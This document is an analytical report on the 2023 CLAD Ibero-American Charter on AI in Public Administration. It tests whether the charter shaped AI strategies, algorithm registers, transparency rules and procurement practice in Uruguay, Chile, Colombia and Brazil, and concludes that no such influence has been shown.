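# The CLAD Charter on Artificial Intelligence and Its Influence on Public-Sector AI Policy in Latin America

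## What the charter asks governments to do, and how to tell whether they did it

The Ibero-American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration is a voluntary agreement on how governments should adopt and oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work. The Latin American Centre for Development Administration, known by its Spanish initials CLAD, approved it on 20 November 2023. CLAD is an intergovernmental body for public administration based in Caracas, and its members include Latin American states, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. The charter follows earlier Ibero-American charters on subjects such as electronic government and public innovation.

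The charter is soft law, an agreed text that states commitments or guidance but creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Such a text matters only if governments write it into their own strategies, rules and budgets. Uptake means a change in a national policy, rule or practice that someone can trace to the charter. Such changes are hard to trace because Latin American governments were already writing AI policy before 2023 and had several other international texts to draw on.

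### Approval and legal force

CLAD's Directive Council, on which the member countries sit, approved the charter in Varadero, Cuba. An agreement in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2025) identifies the session as the council's 53rd ordinary meeting. Four days later, delegates to CLAD's annual congress recorded in CLAD's *Declaración de La Habana* (2023) that the vote had been unanimous. CLAD then had 23 member countries and one observer. Voting for the charter placed no obligation on a government, so the unanimous vote is less significant than it sounds.

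Ministers, not the council, were meant to make the final decision on the charter. The preamble to CLAD's *Carta Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial en la Administración Pública* states that the conference of public administration ministers would adopt it at their next meeting. Whether they did is unconfirmed. The latest declaration found from their conference is SEGIB's *Declaración* (2022), which the ministers issued in Santo Domingo on 25 May 2022, a year and a half before the charter. (SEGIB is the Ibero-American General Secretariat, which supports the region's summits.) Spain hosted the November 2026 summit, and the Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores' web page *Secretaría Pro Tempore* listed the preparatory meetings. In June 2026, the page had entries for education, environment, health, culture and several other fields, but none for public administration. This is weak evidence that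 the ministers did not meet, because a meeting in the last months before the summit would not appear there.

A different group of ministers, those for digital transformation and AI, did meet in Madrid that November. They agreed to create an Ibero-American AI alliance, which was launched on 3 November according to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). According to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026), they also validated standards by CLAD and the Ibero-American data protection network, on data protection and on identification and interoperability in digital government. Those standards are also non-binding, and they are separate from the charter, so validating them did not amount to adopting it.

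Adoption by the public administration ministers would have added political weight but no legal force. Under the preamble, the ministers would only recommend that member states apply the charter "de manera voluntaria y decidida" (voluntarily and decisively), through whatever laws or other measures their constitutional and administrative practice allows. Some later passages sound stricter but don't override the preamble. For instance, public administrations "establecerán" (will establish) data units, and member states will create supervisory bodies "en su caso" (where appropriate).

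CLAD also left out the mechanisms that sometimes make soft law effective. The charter has no duty to report, no deadlines, no indicators and no review date, so governments have no set way to show whether they followed it. The scope clause makes the charter's use even harder to trace, because it includes regional and municipal governments, with special mention of the smallest and poorest administrations. A town council could apply the charter without any change in national policy.

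### The measures

Most of the charter consists of principles and lists of benefits and risks, which are too general to check against what governments have done. Chapters 4 and 5 are more concrete. The table lists their main measures and the kind of national document or practice that would correspond to each.

| Measure | What CLAD asks for | What would correspond to it in a country |
|---|---|---|
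| National strategy (4.1) | A strategy for AI in society as a whole, with a part on the public sector and the money and staff to carry it out | A strategy with funded actions for public administration |
| Risk levels (5.3) | At least three levels: low, high and extreme, the last of them unacceptable | A rule that sorts government systems by risk and attaches duties to each level |
| Algorithm register (5.4) | A national public list of the automated systems that government bodies use | A list open to anyone, which agencies have to fill in |
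| Oversight authority (5.4) | A national body to supervise, audit and evaluate algorithms | A named body with the power to audit agencies |
| Sandboxes (5.5) | Controlled trials under a supervising authority, with some rules relaxed | A trial scheme that public agencies can enter |
| Data units (5.1) | Offices responsible for the management and quality of public data | A data office with authority across ministries |
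| Open architectures (5.2) | Infrastructure that public managers control and that is neutral between present and future suppliers | Technical or contract rules against dependence on one supplier |
| Staff training (5.8, 5.9) | New technical skills for managers and staff, balanced with humanistic, social and ethical knowledge | Courses with a budget and a target group |

The risk levels are the most detailed of these. Low-risk systems, such as content recommenders, need basic transparency so that people know they are dealing with a machine and can decide whether to continue using it. The high level covers systems that can directly harm fundamental rights, safety or privacy, with examples from health, education, employment, public benefits, border control and justice. Agencies should register these systems and evaluate them before launch and throughout their use. The extreme level covers highly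 invasive real-time biometrics, manipulation of behaviour and social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct, traits or economic status.

Even here the charter leaves a good deal open. CLAD offers the three levels only as orientation. It labels the high level "aceptable/no aceptable" without saying where the line falls, and it labels the extreme level "no aceptable" without prohibiting systems at that level. The clause ends by inviting national legislatures to set up mechanisms that protect human rights. The register clause is looser still. It says people should be able to learn the reasons behind automated decisions but doesn't list what an entry must contain, so two countries could build very different registers and both claim to have followed it.

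### Procurement

The charter contains almost no guidance on how governments should buy AI, even though they buy much of it from private companies and purchasing rules are an obvious place to look for the charter's influence. The Spanish term for procurement, "contratación pública", occurs once, in section 4.2, as the thirteenth item in a list of fields, from education and health to good government, that a country might choose to strengthen with AI. The mention therefore concerns the use of AI in procurement, for example to examine tenders, rather than the terms on which a ministry should buy an AI system.

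The charter has no chapter or heading on procurement. When Ramos Larraburu presented it in April 2024, he listed eleven headings for its final recommendations, and procurement was not among them. A purchasing officer would find no model contract clauses, questions for bidders, or rules on who owns the data or may inspect the code.

Three passages in the charter touch on how governments buy AI. Section 5.2 calls for open architectures and neutrality between suppliers. Section 2.4 lists, as a challenge, keeping public authorities independent of private corporations when creating and running algorithms. Section 5.10 favours partnerships with local firms, provided that strategic capacities stay in public hands. An official could base a tender requirement on any of these passages, but would have to write it without further guidance from the charter. Any detail in a country's rules for buying AI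 therefore comes from other sources.

Such points are best checked in the Spanish text. No clause ranks the language versions, but the English one, CLAD's *Ibero American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Service*, is too loose to rely on. Its translators turned public administration into "civil service" and stakeholders into "stockholders", and they replaced the name of an OECD recommendation with that of an EU document. Other errors change the substance. The Spanish text allows people to appeal against the effects of an AI system, while the English refers to making "use of AI potential effects". The Spanish also requires that decisions based on algorithms always be open to challenge, a requirement the English omits.

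### Why resemblance proves little

Most of the measures in the table are shared provisions, meaning they also appear in other international texts, of which three matter most. The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, is a non-binding global text on ethics and human rights. The OECD Principles of 2019, also non-binding, cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability. The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law in the European Union that ties duties to levels of risk and prohibits some uses.

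The charter's drafters drew on the same sources. In the preamble they discuss the UNESCO and OECD texts and the European Commission's earlier white paper on AI. Criado (2024) writes in *Inteligencia Artificial en el Sector Público latinoamericano* that the charter's three risk levels follow the EU's legislative proposal. Criado, of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, worked with CLAD on a questionnaire sent to governments during the drafting. A Latin American ministry that sorts its systems by risk may have taken the idea from the EU, from CLAD, or from a neighbour that had borrowed it from one of them, so the sorting is weak evidence of the charter's influence. It is weaker still in Spain and Portugal, where EU law requires risk levels anyway.

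A policy's date is only limited evidence of the charter's influence. A policy from before November 2023 cannot derive from the approved charter. A later one might, but ChatGPT had appeared a year before the Varadero meeting, and governments everywhere had their own reasons to write AI rules. Influence can also run the other way. Uruguay already had a strategy for AI in public administration in 2020, and Criado describes the charter as a condensation of the ideas of the national officials and experts who helped write it. A country's policy may therefore resemble the charter because its own officials helped shape the charter.

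### Four tests of uptake

Better evidence comes in four grades. The weakest is a mention of the charter by name in a national document. It shows that the drafters knew the charter and thought it worth citing, but not that they changed anything because of it, since governments often open a policy with a list of international precedents. Such mentions are easy to find by searching for the charter's title, which in Brazilian documents is that of the Portuguese version, CLAD's *Carta Ibero-Americana de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública* (2024). An omission can also be informative. If a ministry cites UNESCO and the OECD at length but leaves out the charter, its officials either did not know the text or did not need it.

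A distinctive provision is a concept or measure that is in the charter but not in the UNESCO, OECD or EU texts. If one appears in a national policy, the drafters must have found it somewhere other than those three texts. This is stronger evidence of influence than a mention of the charter because it concerns the content of the policy. Its weakness is that CLAD and the ministry could both have borrowed the provision from an earlier book or article.

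The next sign of uptake is a rule or budget that applies the charter, such as a decree, a binding guideline or a funded programme that carries out one of its measures and explicitly cites the charter as a basis. Without a reference to CLAD, even a well-funded algorithm register is not evidence of uptake.

The strongest evidence, and the only kind that directly addresses cause, is testimony or drafting records that attribute a particular choice to the charter, such as minutes, successive drafts, replies to a consultation, or an account by an official who took part. Records are worth more than recollection, and praise from an official at a CLAD congress counts for less because it is partly courtesy to the host.

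### Candidates for a distinctive provision

A strategy that uses the four stages of AI development in section 2.2 of the charter could have taken them straight from the investor Kai-Fu Lee instead of from CLAD. The stages are Internet AI (recommendation systems on online platforms), Business AI (prediction from the data that organisations have accumulated), Perception AI (sensors and smart devices that merge the physical and digital worlds) and Autonomous AI. Lee's widely read book *AI Superpowers* (2018) had already set out four waves of AI with the same names in the same order. CLAD even calls its own stages "olas" (waves), but the main text of the charter does not credit him.

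CLAD's unusual additions to the scheme are stronger evidence of influence, because a national document that repeated them would very probably have drawn on the charter. The charter assigns the first two stages to "weak" AI and the last two to "strong" AI, and it places the generation of text, images and video under Business AI. It also describes the fourth stage as a hypothetical future of machines that decide, create and feel, whereas Lee meant self-driving cars, drones and robots.

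The distinction between AI "in" and AI "from" public administration is a better candidate. AI "in" the administration covers what governments do to bring the technology into their own agencies, staff and structures, while AI "from" the administration covers what they do through regulation, funding or training to promote it in the rest of society. Criado considers the distinction important because many national policies and the EU AI Act concentrate on AI "from" the administration and neglect the state as a user. The idea that a government both uses and regulates AI is common and certainly older than the charter. Only the paired wording, "desde y en", points to CLAD, and a ministry could have taken even that from Criado's own articles.

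Criado also lists terms he considers new in the charter, including sandboxes, algorithmic audits, neurotechnologies, transhumanism and "public employment 4.0". The first two are no use as markers of the charter's influence because both were in wide circulation before 2023, and UNESCO's Recommendation also covers neurotechnologies. "Empleo público 4.0" is rarer, though it adapts the familiar slogan "Industry 4.0". The name of the top risk level may be a better marker, since CLAD calls it "extremo" while the EU uses "unacceptable". If a national rule has three risk levels and calls the highest one "extremo", it would be worth checking where that wording came from.

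## What the national AI strategies of Uruguay, Chile, Colombia and Brazil say

The national AI strategies of Uruguay and Chile do not mention CLAD or its charter. The first half of Colombia's policy, which contains its international commitments, its concepts and most of its diagnosis, does not mention them either. It is unconfirmed whether Brazil's plan mentions the charter. All four countries belong to CLAD, and Uruguay, Chile and Colombia approved their documents after the charter. Uruguay and Chile therefore fail the easiest of the four tests of uptake, a mention by name, and nothing so far suggests that Colombia passes it.

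### The international texts that governments credit

The three governments credit other international texts freely, above all the recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD. Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024*, which runs to 2030, expressly bases its ten guiding principles on those two recommendations. It also reproduces the OECD's definitions of an AI system, its life cycle and the actors involved in it. It takes further standards from the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, and presents its principles as a way to carry out a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024. It draws on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights for the duties of companies.

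Chile's list of international sources is shorter. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación set out the country's updated policy in a decree, *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), which opens with the OECD's definition of an AI system. Much of the policy's evidence comes from UNESCO's readiness assessment, which measures how prepared a country is to apply the UNESCO recommendation. The ministry also credits the Santiago Declaration, which governments of the region signed in October 2023 at a summit convened by Chile, UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean.

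That declaration makes the charter's absence more striking. The ministry complains that Latin American countries had little part in writing the world's AI principles, and it wants the region to speak with a common voice. The charter, which CLAD's members approved unanimously a month after the Santiago summit, would have suited that argument well.

Colombia's National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES) issued the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), also called CONPES 4144. The policy identifies the OECD and UNESCO recommendations as the two ethical frameworks that Colombia has adopted. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, UNESCO's definition of ethics and the definition of risk from NIST, the US standards institute. Its list of abbreviations includes the OECD, UNESCO, CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and the International Labour Organization,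 but not CLAD. The second half, which contains the chapter on public entities and the bibliography, may still cite the charter.

### Whether the charter came too late

Uruguay's omission looks at first like a matter of timing. AGESIC, the country's e-government agency, began reviewing the earlier strategy in June 2023, and Gobierno de Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo “Inteligencia Artificial”* records the first public dialogue on 28 June. The law requiring a national strategy "based on international standards" dates from 6 November 2023, two weeks before CLAD's council met in Varadero.

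Most of the drafting came later, however. AGESIC put a draft out for public consultation from 16 September to 21 October 2024, ten months after the charter. A public-sector committee on AI and data then approved the final text, according to Convergencialatina's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), a trade press report of 27 November. The drafters had ample time to add the charter, as they were still adding other international references in those last weeks. They cite the UN's Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted six days after the consultation opened, and a regional digital agenda that governments approved in Santiago that November.

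Chile had less time, since the president signed the decree on 11 April 2024, less than five months after Varadero. UNESCO's assessment and the expert committee's review were already complete by then. But the ministry was still gathering material in 2024. It held an online consultation on governance and ethics from January to March, with 640 participants, and it cites an OECD paper published that year. The decree appeared in the official gazette only in January 2025.

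Timing explains least in Colombia, where CONPES approved its policy on 14 February 2025, almost fifteen months after the charter. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) is a draft of that policy dated 6 August 2024. The draft's title page lists the planning department, the ministries of technology and science, and "other entities" as authors, while the final version lists the planning department, six ministries and the office of the presidency. It is unconfirmed whether the drafters added or removed any mention of the charter between the two versions. The approved policy was still current in March 2026, when Colombia's school of public administration presented it to officials as the national AI policy (ESAP, 2026).

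The charter's non-binding status doesn't explain the omissions either. Uruguay cites a non-binding UN resolution that it supported alongside more than 120 other states. A government that wanted to show its international credentials could also have cited its vote in CLAD's council.

More likely, different officials handled the charter and the national strategies. CLAD intended the charter for ministers of public administration, but a digital agency led the strategy in Uruguay, a science ministry in Chile, and a planning department with the technology and science ministries in Colombia. Colombia's civil service department is not listed on the title page of CONPES 4144. Uruguay's civil service office took part in the dialogues as one of more than 40 state institutions, but UNESCO and CAF gave Uruguay technical help throughout the process, and their assessment tools shaped its first stage. This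 explanation is inferred from which bodies worked on the strategies, and no official has confirmed it.

### What the governments plan for the public sector

Most of the charter's concrete measures have a counterpart in Uruguay's strategy. The government plans to assess AI use across the state, then draw up an adoption plan that keeps other service channels open so that everyone has access. It would train officials at every level, as well as legislators, judges and regulators. It also wants shared computing infrastructure for all state bodies, open and interoperable specifications, models for auditing AI systems, a procurement policy and a stronger public observatory of AI in the state.

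For several of these measures, the strategy cites sources other than the charter. It bases the proposal for sandboxes on article 75 of the same November 2023 law that requires the strategy. On neurotechnologies, it refers to an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council. The strategy also builds on AGESIC's 2020 AI strategy, which already covered governance, skills and the use of AI in public administration.

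The treatment of risk is equally inconclusive about the charter's influence. Uruguay wants a national consensus on which uses of AI are "inaceptables" (unacceptable) and will consider banning or suspending those uses. The term is consistent with both the EU's risk scale and the charter's. However, the strategy does not include the charter's three risk levels, and it goes further than CLAD did by considering bans.

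Chile's policy is less specific. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación proposes to speed up the modernisation of the state with AI, train public employees in its ethical use, publicise successful projects and set standards for transparency, accountability and data protection. It also wants to modernise how agencies buy AI and add ethical requirements to public purchasing. The policy has no risk scale, algorithm register or named oversight authority. The ministry defines a sandbox in the glossary but doesn't propose one. It leaves the details to a later action plan, so few provisions are specific enough to compare with the charter.

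Colombia comes closest to meeting the charter's request for a funded strategy with a part on public administration. CONPES approved 106 actions up to 2030, covering the whole economy and society, at a cost of about 479 billion pesos. One of the six strands promotes AI use in public entities, companies and regions. Others include checks on whether public bodies apply ethical principles, and better data sharing between agencies.

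Several Colombian measures on AI also predate the charter. Colombia's 2019 policy on digital transformation and AI set out 21 actions to prepare for AI and related technologies. A 2021 presidential directive and a 2022 decree directed public entities to assess whether AI suited their needs, analyse the risks, document their decisions and train staff. Colombian sandboxes date back to a 2020 law, and the data protection authority opened one for AI projects in 2021.

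Colombia's drafters share the charter's concern about weaker local administrations, but they base it on national figures. In the government's digital government index, national bodies scored 67.58 out of 100 for basing decisions on data, while regional and local bodies scored 30.79. Officials could see from these figures, without relying on CLAD, that small administrations lag behind.

### Distinctive provisions

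None of the charter's distinctive provisions appears in Uruguay's strategy, Chile's policy or the first half of Colombia's. The missing provisions include the four stages of AI with CLAD's additions and the wordings "desde y en", "empleo público 4.0" and "extremo".

The nearest match is a passage in Colombia's diagnosis that describes governments as users and sometimes developers of AI, as well as regulators. The same idea is behind CLAD's distinction between AI "in" and AI "from" public administration, but CONPES attributes it to a 2024 OECD publication and doesn't use CLAD's wording. At least in Colombia, then, the idea has a documented source other than the charter.

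Brazil's plan for 2024–2028 is not yet evidence for or against the charter's influence. Its public-sector measures, the international texts it credits and any use it makes of the charter are still unconfirmed, as marked in the table.

| Country | Date | Responsible body | Main international texts credited | Charter named | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | Approved November 2024 | AGESIC, with a public-sector committee on AI and data | UNESCO, OECD, Council of Europe, UN | No | None |
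| Chile | Decree of April 2024, published January 2025 | Ministry of Science | OECD, UNESCO, Santiago Declaration | No | None |
| Colombia | February 2025 | CONPES, with the technology and science ministries in the lead | OECD, UNESCO | Not in the first half | None in the first half |
| Brazil | Plan for 2024–2028 | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

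The table describes the texts as the governments approved them, so later revisions could change the result. Uruguay has promised a mid-term review before 2030. Chile's policy runs to 2031, and its action plan had yet to be written when the decree was published.

### How much silence proves

A strategy that never mentions the charter may still contain material borrowed from it, because drafters don't always name their sources. In Chile's policy, six of the seven guidelines under the first principle repeat, nearly word for word, principles that the European Parliament proposed for the EU AI Act in June 2023. One of them is that AI systems should serve people and respect human dignity and personal autonomy. Chile's Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación credits neither the Parliament nor the EU. It could also have borrowed from the CLAD charter without credit, but then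 some of the charter's unusual wording would probably appear in the policy, as the Parliament's does.

Colombia's strategy cites sources for nearly everything, including a recruitment company's figures on how much more software engineers earn when they work for foreign firms. If its drafters had consulted the charter when writing about ethics and governance, they would probably have cited it. Chile's bibliography has only fifteen entries, so the charter's absence from it is weaker evidence that the drafters didn't consult it.

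An official who had worked on the charter, or a consultant who had read it, could also have proposed one of its ideas at a meeting without naming the source. The known advisers were mostly affiliated with other organisations. Gobierno de Uruguay's list of participants in an expert dialogue for Uruguay's strategy included Carolina Aguerre, a UNESCO consultant, and Javier Barreiro, a former technology director of AGESIC who had promoted the 2020 strategy and was advising the Inter-American Development Bank. In Chile, the expert committee named in Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) included the head of the national research agency and a computer scientist who directs the national AI centre. These affiliations are not evidence of contact with CLAD, though they do not rule it out.

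Colombia's government held more than 15 technical meetings with 150 representatives, including some from multilateral organisations, and collected over 200 proposals for action. The policy's introduction doesn't name the organisations. Uruguay does name the international bodies that joined its dialogues, and CLAD is not among the five listed: CAF, UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Organization of American States and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

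Uruguay's public consultation is the most promising place to look for an unacknowledged link to the charter, because it took place after the charter and produced written proposals. Gobierno de Uruguay counted 78 contributions from 17 organisations and individuals, including one multilateral body that it does not name, and accepted 63 per cent of the contributions in whole or in part. If a submission cited the charter and the September draft was then changed to match it in the final text, that could show influence even though the strategy does not mention the charter.

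## What guidelines, algorithm registers and procurement rules show

No evidence so far links any guideline, algorithm register or purchasing rule in Uruguay, Chile, Colombia or Brazil to the charter. The two main instruments have other, well-documented origins. Uruguay's register of AI systems began as a commitment in a 2021 open government plan, and Colombia's transparency rules carry out an order of its Constitutional Court.

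Guidelines, registers and tenders are a fairer test of the charter's influence than the national strategies, which cover the whole economy. Like the charter, they concern how the administration works, and the officials who write them are closer to CLAD's intended readers.

| Country | Instrument | Issuer and date | Status | Origin or sources credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | Observatory of AI in the State | AGESIC and the access-to-information unit, promised December 2021 | Operating, with voluntary reporting | Open government plan |
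| Uruguay | Recommendations on algorithmic transparency | AGESIC, 2024 | In force, not mandatory | UNESCO, OECD, AGESIC's 2020 strategy |
| Uruguay | Policy on buying AI | Promised in the 2024 strategy | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Colombia | Joint Directive 007 | Inspector general's and ombudsman's offices, 2025 | Binding | Constitutional Court ruling |
| Colombia | Legal guidelines for buying AI | Procurement agency | In preparation in 2026 | OECD, UN, World Economic Forum, EU and UK texts in the preparatory study |
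| Chile | Tender templates with ethical safeguards | ChileCompra, date unconfirmed | Legal force unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Brazil | Pilot projects in São Paulo | A centre working with the World Economic Forum, by 2022 | Pilots | World Economic Forum |
| Brazil | Federal rules for buying AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Uruguay's observatory

Uruguay's Observatory of AI in the State is the closest known match to the register that the charter recommends. It publishes information on AI projects across public bodies in one place. According to *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Observatory* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the observatory also offers guidelines to institutions and monitors progress on the national AI and data strategies.

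AGESIC's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024) attributes the observatory to commitment 1.6 of the country's fifth open government plan, which AGESIC took on with the Access to Public Information Unit. Such plans are sets of transparency promises that governments make as members of the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance. CLAD recommended a register in November 2023, and AGESIC told public bodies how to report to one in 2024, but that sequence alone does not show that the observatory came from CLAD's recommendation.

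The government presented that plan in December 2021, almost two years before the charter, according to the Government of Uruguay's *Informe Final de Autoevaluación País del Quinto Plan de Acción Nacional* (2025), and approved it by decree in 2022. The Government of Uruguay's *5to Plan de Acción Nacional de Gobierno Abierto 2021-2024* (2022) commits the state to more transparency in public purchasing, health policy, benefits for businesses and its own use of AI. The register therefore grew out of Uruguay's work on access to information. If it is linked to the charter, Uruguay could as easily have influenced CLAD as the reverse.

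The charter might still have influenced the details, because AGESIC wrote the reporting instructions in 2024. But AGESIC names the UNESCO and OECD recommendations as its international references and says it adapted them for Uruguay. It also builds on its 2020 strategy, whose drafters, it says, had studied Canada and Italy. Its web page *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos* lists only UNESCO and OECD material under international frameworks.

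Comparing definitions of AI helps check which texts a policy draws on. CLAD defines AI as a special, disruptive kind of information and communication technology that can carry out tasks usually considered human. AGESIC instead uses the OECD's definition, a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

AGESIC asks public bodies to report every AI project, whatever its stage of development. The form covers:

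- the system's name, purpose and sector, and the problem it addresses
- the AI techniques, programming languages and software licence
- the partners and departments that built it
- the types of training data
- whether and how a person takes part in the final decision
- the main difficulties during implementation

The form has no field for a risk level, although the charter's registration duty applies to high-risk systems. It also has no field for the criteria behind a decision, although CLAD wants people to be able to learn the reasons for automated decisions. Other Uruguayan laws partly fill that gap. AGESIC notes that the access-to-information law lets anyone ask how a public body's algorithms work, and that a body that cannot explain them has to say why. The data protection law requires bodies that profile people automatically to disclose their criteria, processes and software.

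Uruguay's observatory has a public list, but agencies don't have to report to it. The entry *Recommendations on Algorithmic Transparency* in the AI instruments catalogue of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes classifies AGESIC's text as in force but not mandatory.

The number of agencies that have reported their systems is unconfirmed, as is the completeness of the entries. The Government of Uruguay's *Sexto Plan de Acción Nacional de Gobierno Abierto 2025* (2025), which runs to 2029, includes the observatory among the country's efforts to date. This shows that the government still counts the observatory as open government work, but it is not evidence of compliance.

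### Colombia's transparency directive

Colombian officials had an ethical framework for AI from 2021, but in 2025 the offices of the inspector general and the ombudsman issued binding rules for public bodies in Joint Directive 007. *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda et al., 2026), a study for Colombia's procurement agency, summarises the directive.

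The directive applies to all branches and levels of government, and to private companies that provide public services. They must publish basic information about their algorithmic systems on their websites and update it every year. This information includes each system's name, purpose, status, developer and types of data, and a contact for objections. For high-risk systems, such as those that allocate benefits or predict behaviour, they must also publish the decision criteria, an impact analysis, the measures to reduce risk and the procedure for objecting.

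Much of this fits the charter, which also calls for closer control of high-risk systems and a right to challenge decisions. But the two offices were carrying out the fourth order of the Constitutional Court's ruling T-067 of 2025, which is enough to explain why they wrote the directive. Like AGESIC, they use the OECD's definition of an AI system. Whether the directive cites the charter is unconfirmed.

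Colombia's rules also differ from the charter's idea of a national register, because each public body publishes on its own site. The nearest thing to a central list may be an annual survey of public bodies, with results due as open data every March. Bodies had six months to comply, until about 30 March 2026. No survey results have been found, so compliance is unconfirmed.

Article 23 of the directive also requires any contract to design, develop, buy or use an algorithmic system to include clauses on algorithmic transparency and good development practice. This is the only binding contract requirement specific to algorithms confirmed in the four countries, and the charter does not call for such clauses.

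### How Colombia buys AI

The 2025 national AI policy tasked the procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, with writing legal guidelines for buying AI. The 2026 study by Bonilla Prieto and colleagues is preparation for those guidelines and sets no rules.

The agency searched SECOP, the state's electronic procurement system, for terms related to AI, such as machine learning, data mining and chatbots. It found 54 contracts directly associated with AI between 2020 and 2025 and reported their total value as 67,149 million pesos. The true total is probably 66,861 million, because the study's yearly chart and regional breakdown both add up to that figure. Nearly all the difference comes from 2021, which is listed as 8,219 million pesos in the chart and 8,519 million in a later table.

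Keyword searches miss AI in software contracts whose descriptions don't mention it. They can also overcount, since the study's examples include business intelligence software and drones for aerial surveying. The figures are therefore a rough guide to what agencies label as AI. Spending was small even in the peak year, 2025, when seven contracts accounted for 0.0038 per cent of the national budget.

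Agencies awarded 47.8 per cent of the value directly, without competition, through 11 contracts. They made little use of open tendering, the default under Colombian procurement law. The study attributes this to a lack of specific legal guidance and suggests that a shortage of qualified suppliers may also have contributed. Officials also seem to have been unsure what kind of contract to use, since they recorded more than half of the value under "other". Bodies in Bogotá accounted for almost four-fifths of the spending.

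The agency counted a further 1,130 service contracts related to AI, worth about 764,000 million pesos, more than eleven times the value of the 54 contracts. Most of them paid for outside specialists to design projects, build models and manage systems. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues conclude that the state is outsourcing its technical knowledge instead of building it internally. CLAD had the same concern when it asked governments to keep strategic capacities in public hands, but the Colombian agency based its conclusion on its own contract data.

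The study does not test whether contracts meet the directive's new requirement. Most of the contracts predate that requirement.

### The models that buyers use

Bonilla Prieto and colleagues draw on guidance on buying AI from the OECD, the UN, the World Economic Forum, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but never mention the AI charter. They recommend paying particular attention to EU rules, including how these classify AI uses by risk.

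They do cite CLAD, but for its 2020 charter on innovation in public management rather than its AI charter. The innovation charter is their example of an Ibero-American ethical framework in a list of Latin American instruments relevant to AI. Their footnote links to a copy on the website of Colombia's civil service department and gives 21 May 2026 as the access date, when the AI charter was two and a half years old. They therefore knew of CLAD's charters and wanted an Ibero-American example, yet did not choose the one about AI. They may have confused the two, since a charter on innovation is an odd choice for that list. Even if they did, it would be hard to argue that they had used the AI charter's contents.

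The charter's few points for buyers all have counterparts in the texts that the study does cite:

| Point in the charter | Counterpart in the Colombian study |
|---|---|
| Independence from suppliers | UK guidelines of 2020, which warn against relying too heavily on one supplier and against systems that nobody can inspect |
| Open architectures | The same UK guidelines, which suggest contract terms on interoperability; Colombia's digital strategy for 2023–2026, which asks for interoperable technology |
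| Testing before use | UNESCO's call for impact assessments before and during deployment |

The same points in Colombia's future guidelines would therefore prove little on their own.

The other models are also more practical. The European Commission's model clauses of 2025 have separate versions for high-risk and other systems. The high-risk version covers risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, so a purchasing officer can adapt it directly. The World Economic Forum's toolkit of 2020 has ten guidelines for buyers. More recently, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* offers a step-by-step guide for governments adopting AI. CLAD's own "toolbox" for officials, the course book *Hacia un Estado inteligente* (2026), came after Uruguay's recommendations and Colombia's directive.

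### Purchasing rules in Uruguay, Chile and Brazil

The Government of Uruguay promised a policy on buying AI in its 2024 strategy, under line 1.2(g) on regulatory frameworks, but it is unconfirmed whether it has written one. The state purchasing regulator could also add AI terms to its standard bidding documents. The regulator had already agreed to let citizens help design those documents in the Government of Uruguay's *5th National Open Government Action Plan 2021-2024*, though that commitment covered public contracts in general.

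Templates from Chile's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, require ethical safeguards in tenders, according to OECD information cited by Bonilla Prieto and colleagues. The templates' wording and date are unconfirmed, as is whether agencies must use them. The same authors find no regulation specific to buying AI anywhere in Latin America, which suggests that the templates are not a separate set of legal rules. But their survey of the region contains mistakes, such as describing Chile's AI strategy as still under construction, although the president signed the updated policy in April 2024.

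The best-documented example from Brazil predates the charter. By 2022, a Brazilian centre working with the World Economic Forum had tested the forum's toolkit with São Paulo's metro and the Hospital das Clínicas. The metro wanted a model to predict which sections of track needed maintenance. It discussed the project with potential suppliers and carried out an algorithmic impact assessment to identify risks and ways to reduce them. The hospital used the project to plan how to connect more than 60 separate systems before adopting AI. Both institutions followed the forum's guidance, but neither case shows what the federal government requires of its own buyers.

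Chile and Brazil also use AI to check public purchasing, which the charter lists as a field for AI. ChileCompra uses language models to look for irregularities. Brazil's Alice system flags suspicious tenders and has cut the average audit time from 400 days to eight. Nothing in the Colombian study's account of either system suggests that the charter influenced it.

### Risk levels in draft laws

Bills in Chile and Brazil would turn some of the charter's ideas into law, but the bills take those ideas from the EU AI Act. Chile's bill has four risk levels, from "unacceptable" to no evident risk, while the charter has three. Unlike the charter, the bill would ban systems at the top level. Brazil's bill, which the Senate has approved, would create a regulator. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues describe both bills as still under consideration.

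A bill in Ecuador would ban practices of "riesgo extremo" (extreme risk), register high-risk systems and set up a national authority to control AI. All three measures have counterparts in the charter, and the word "extremo" makes the bill the closest match found so far to the charter's unusual wording, though Ecuador is not one of the four main countries.

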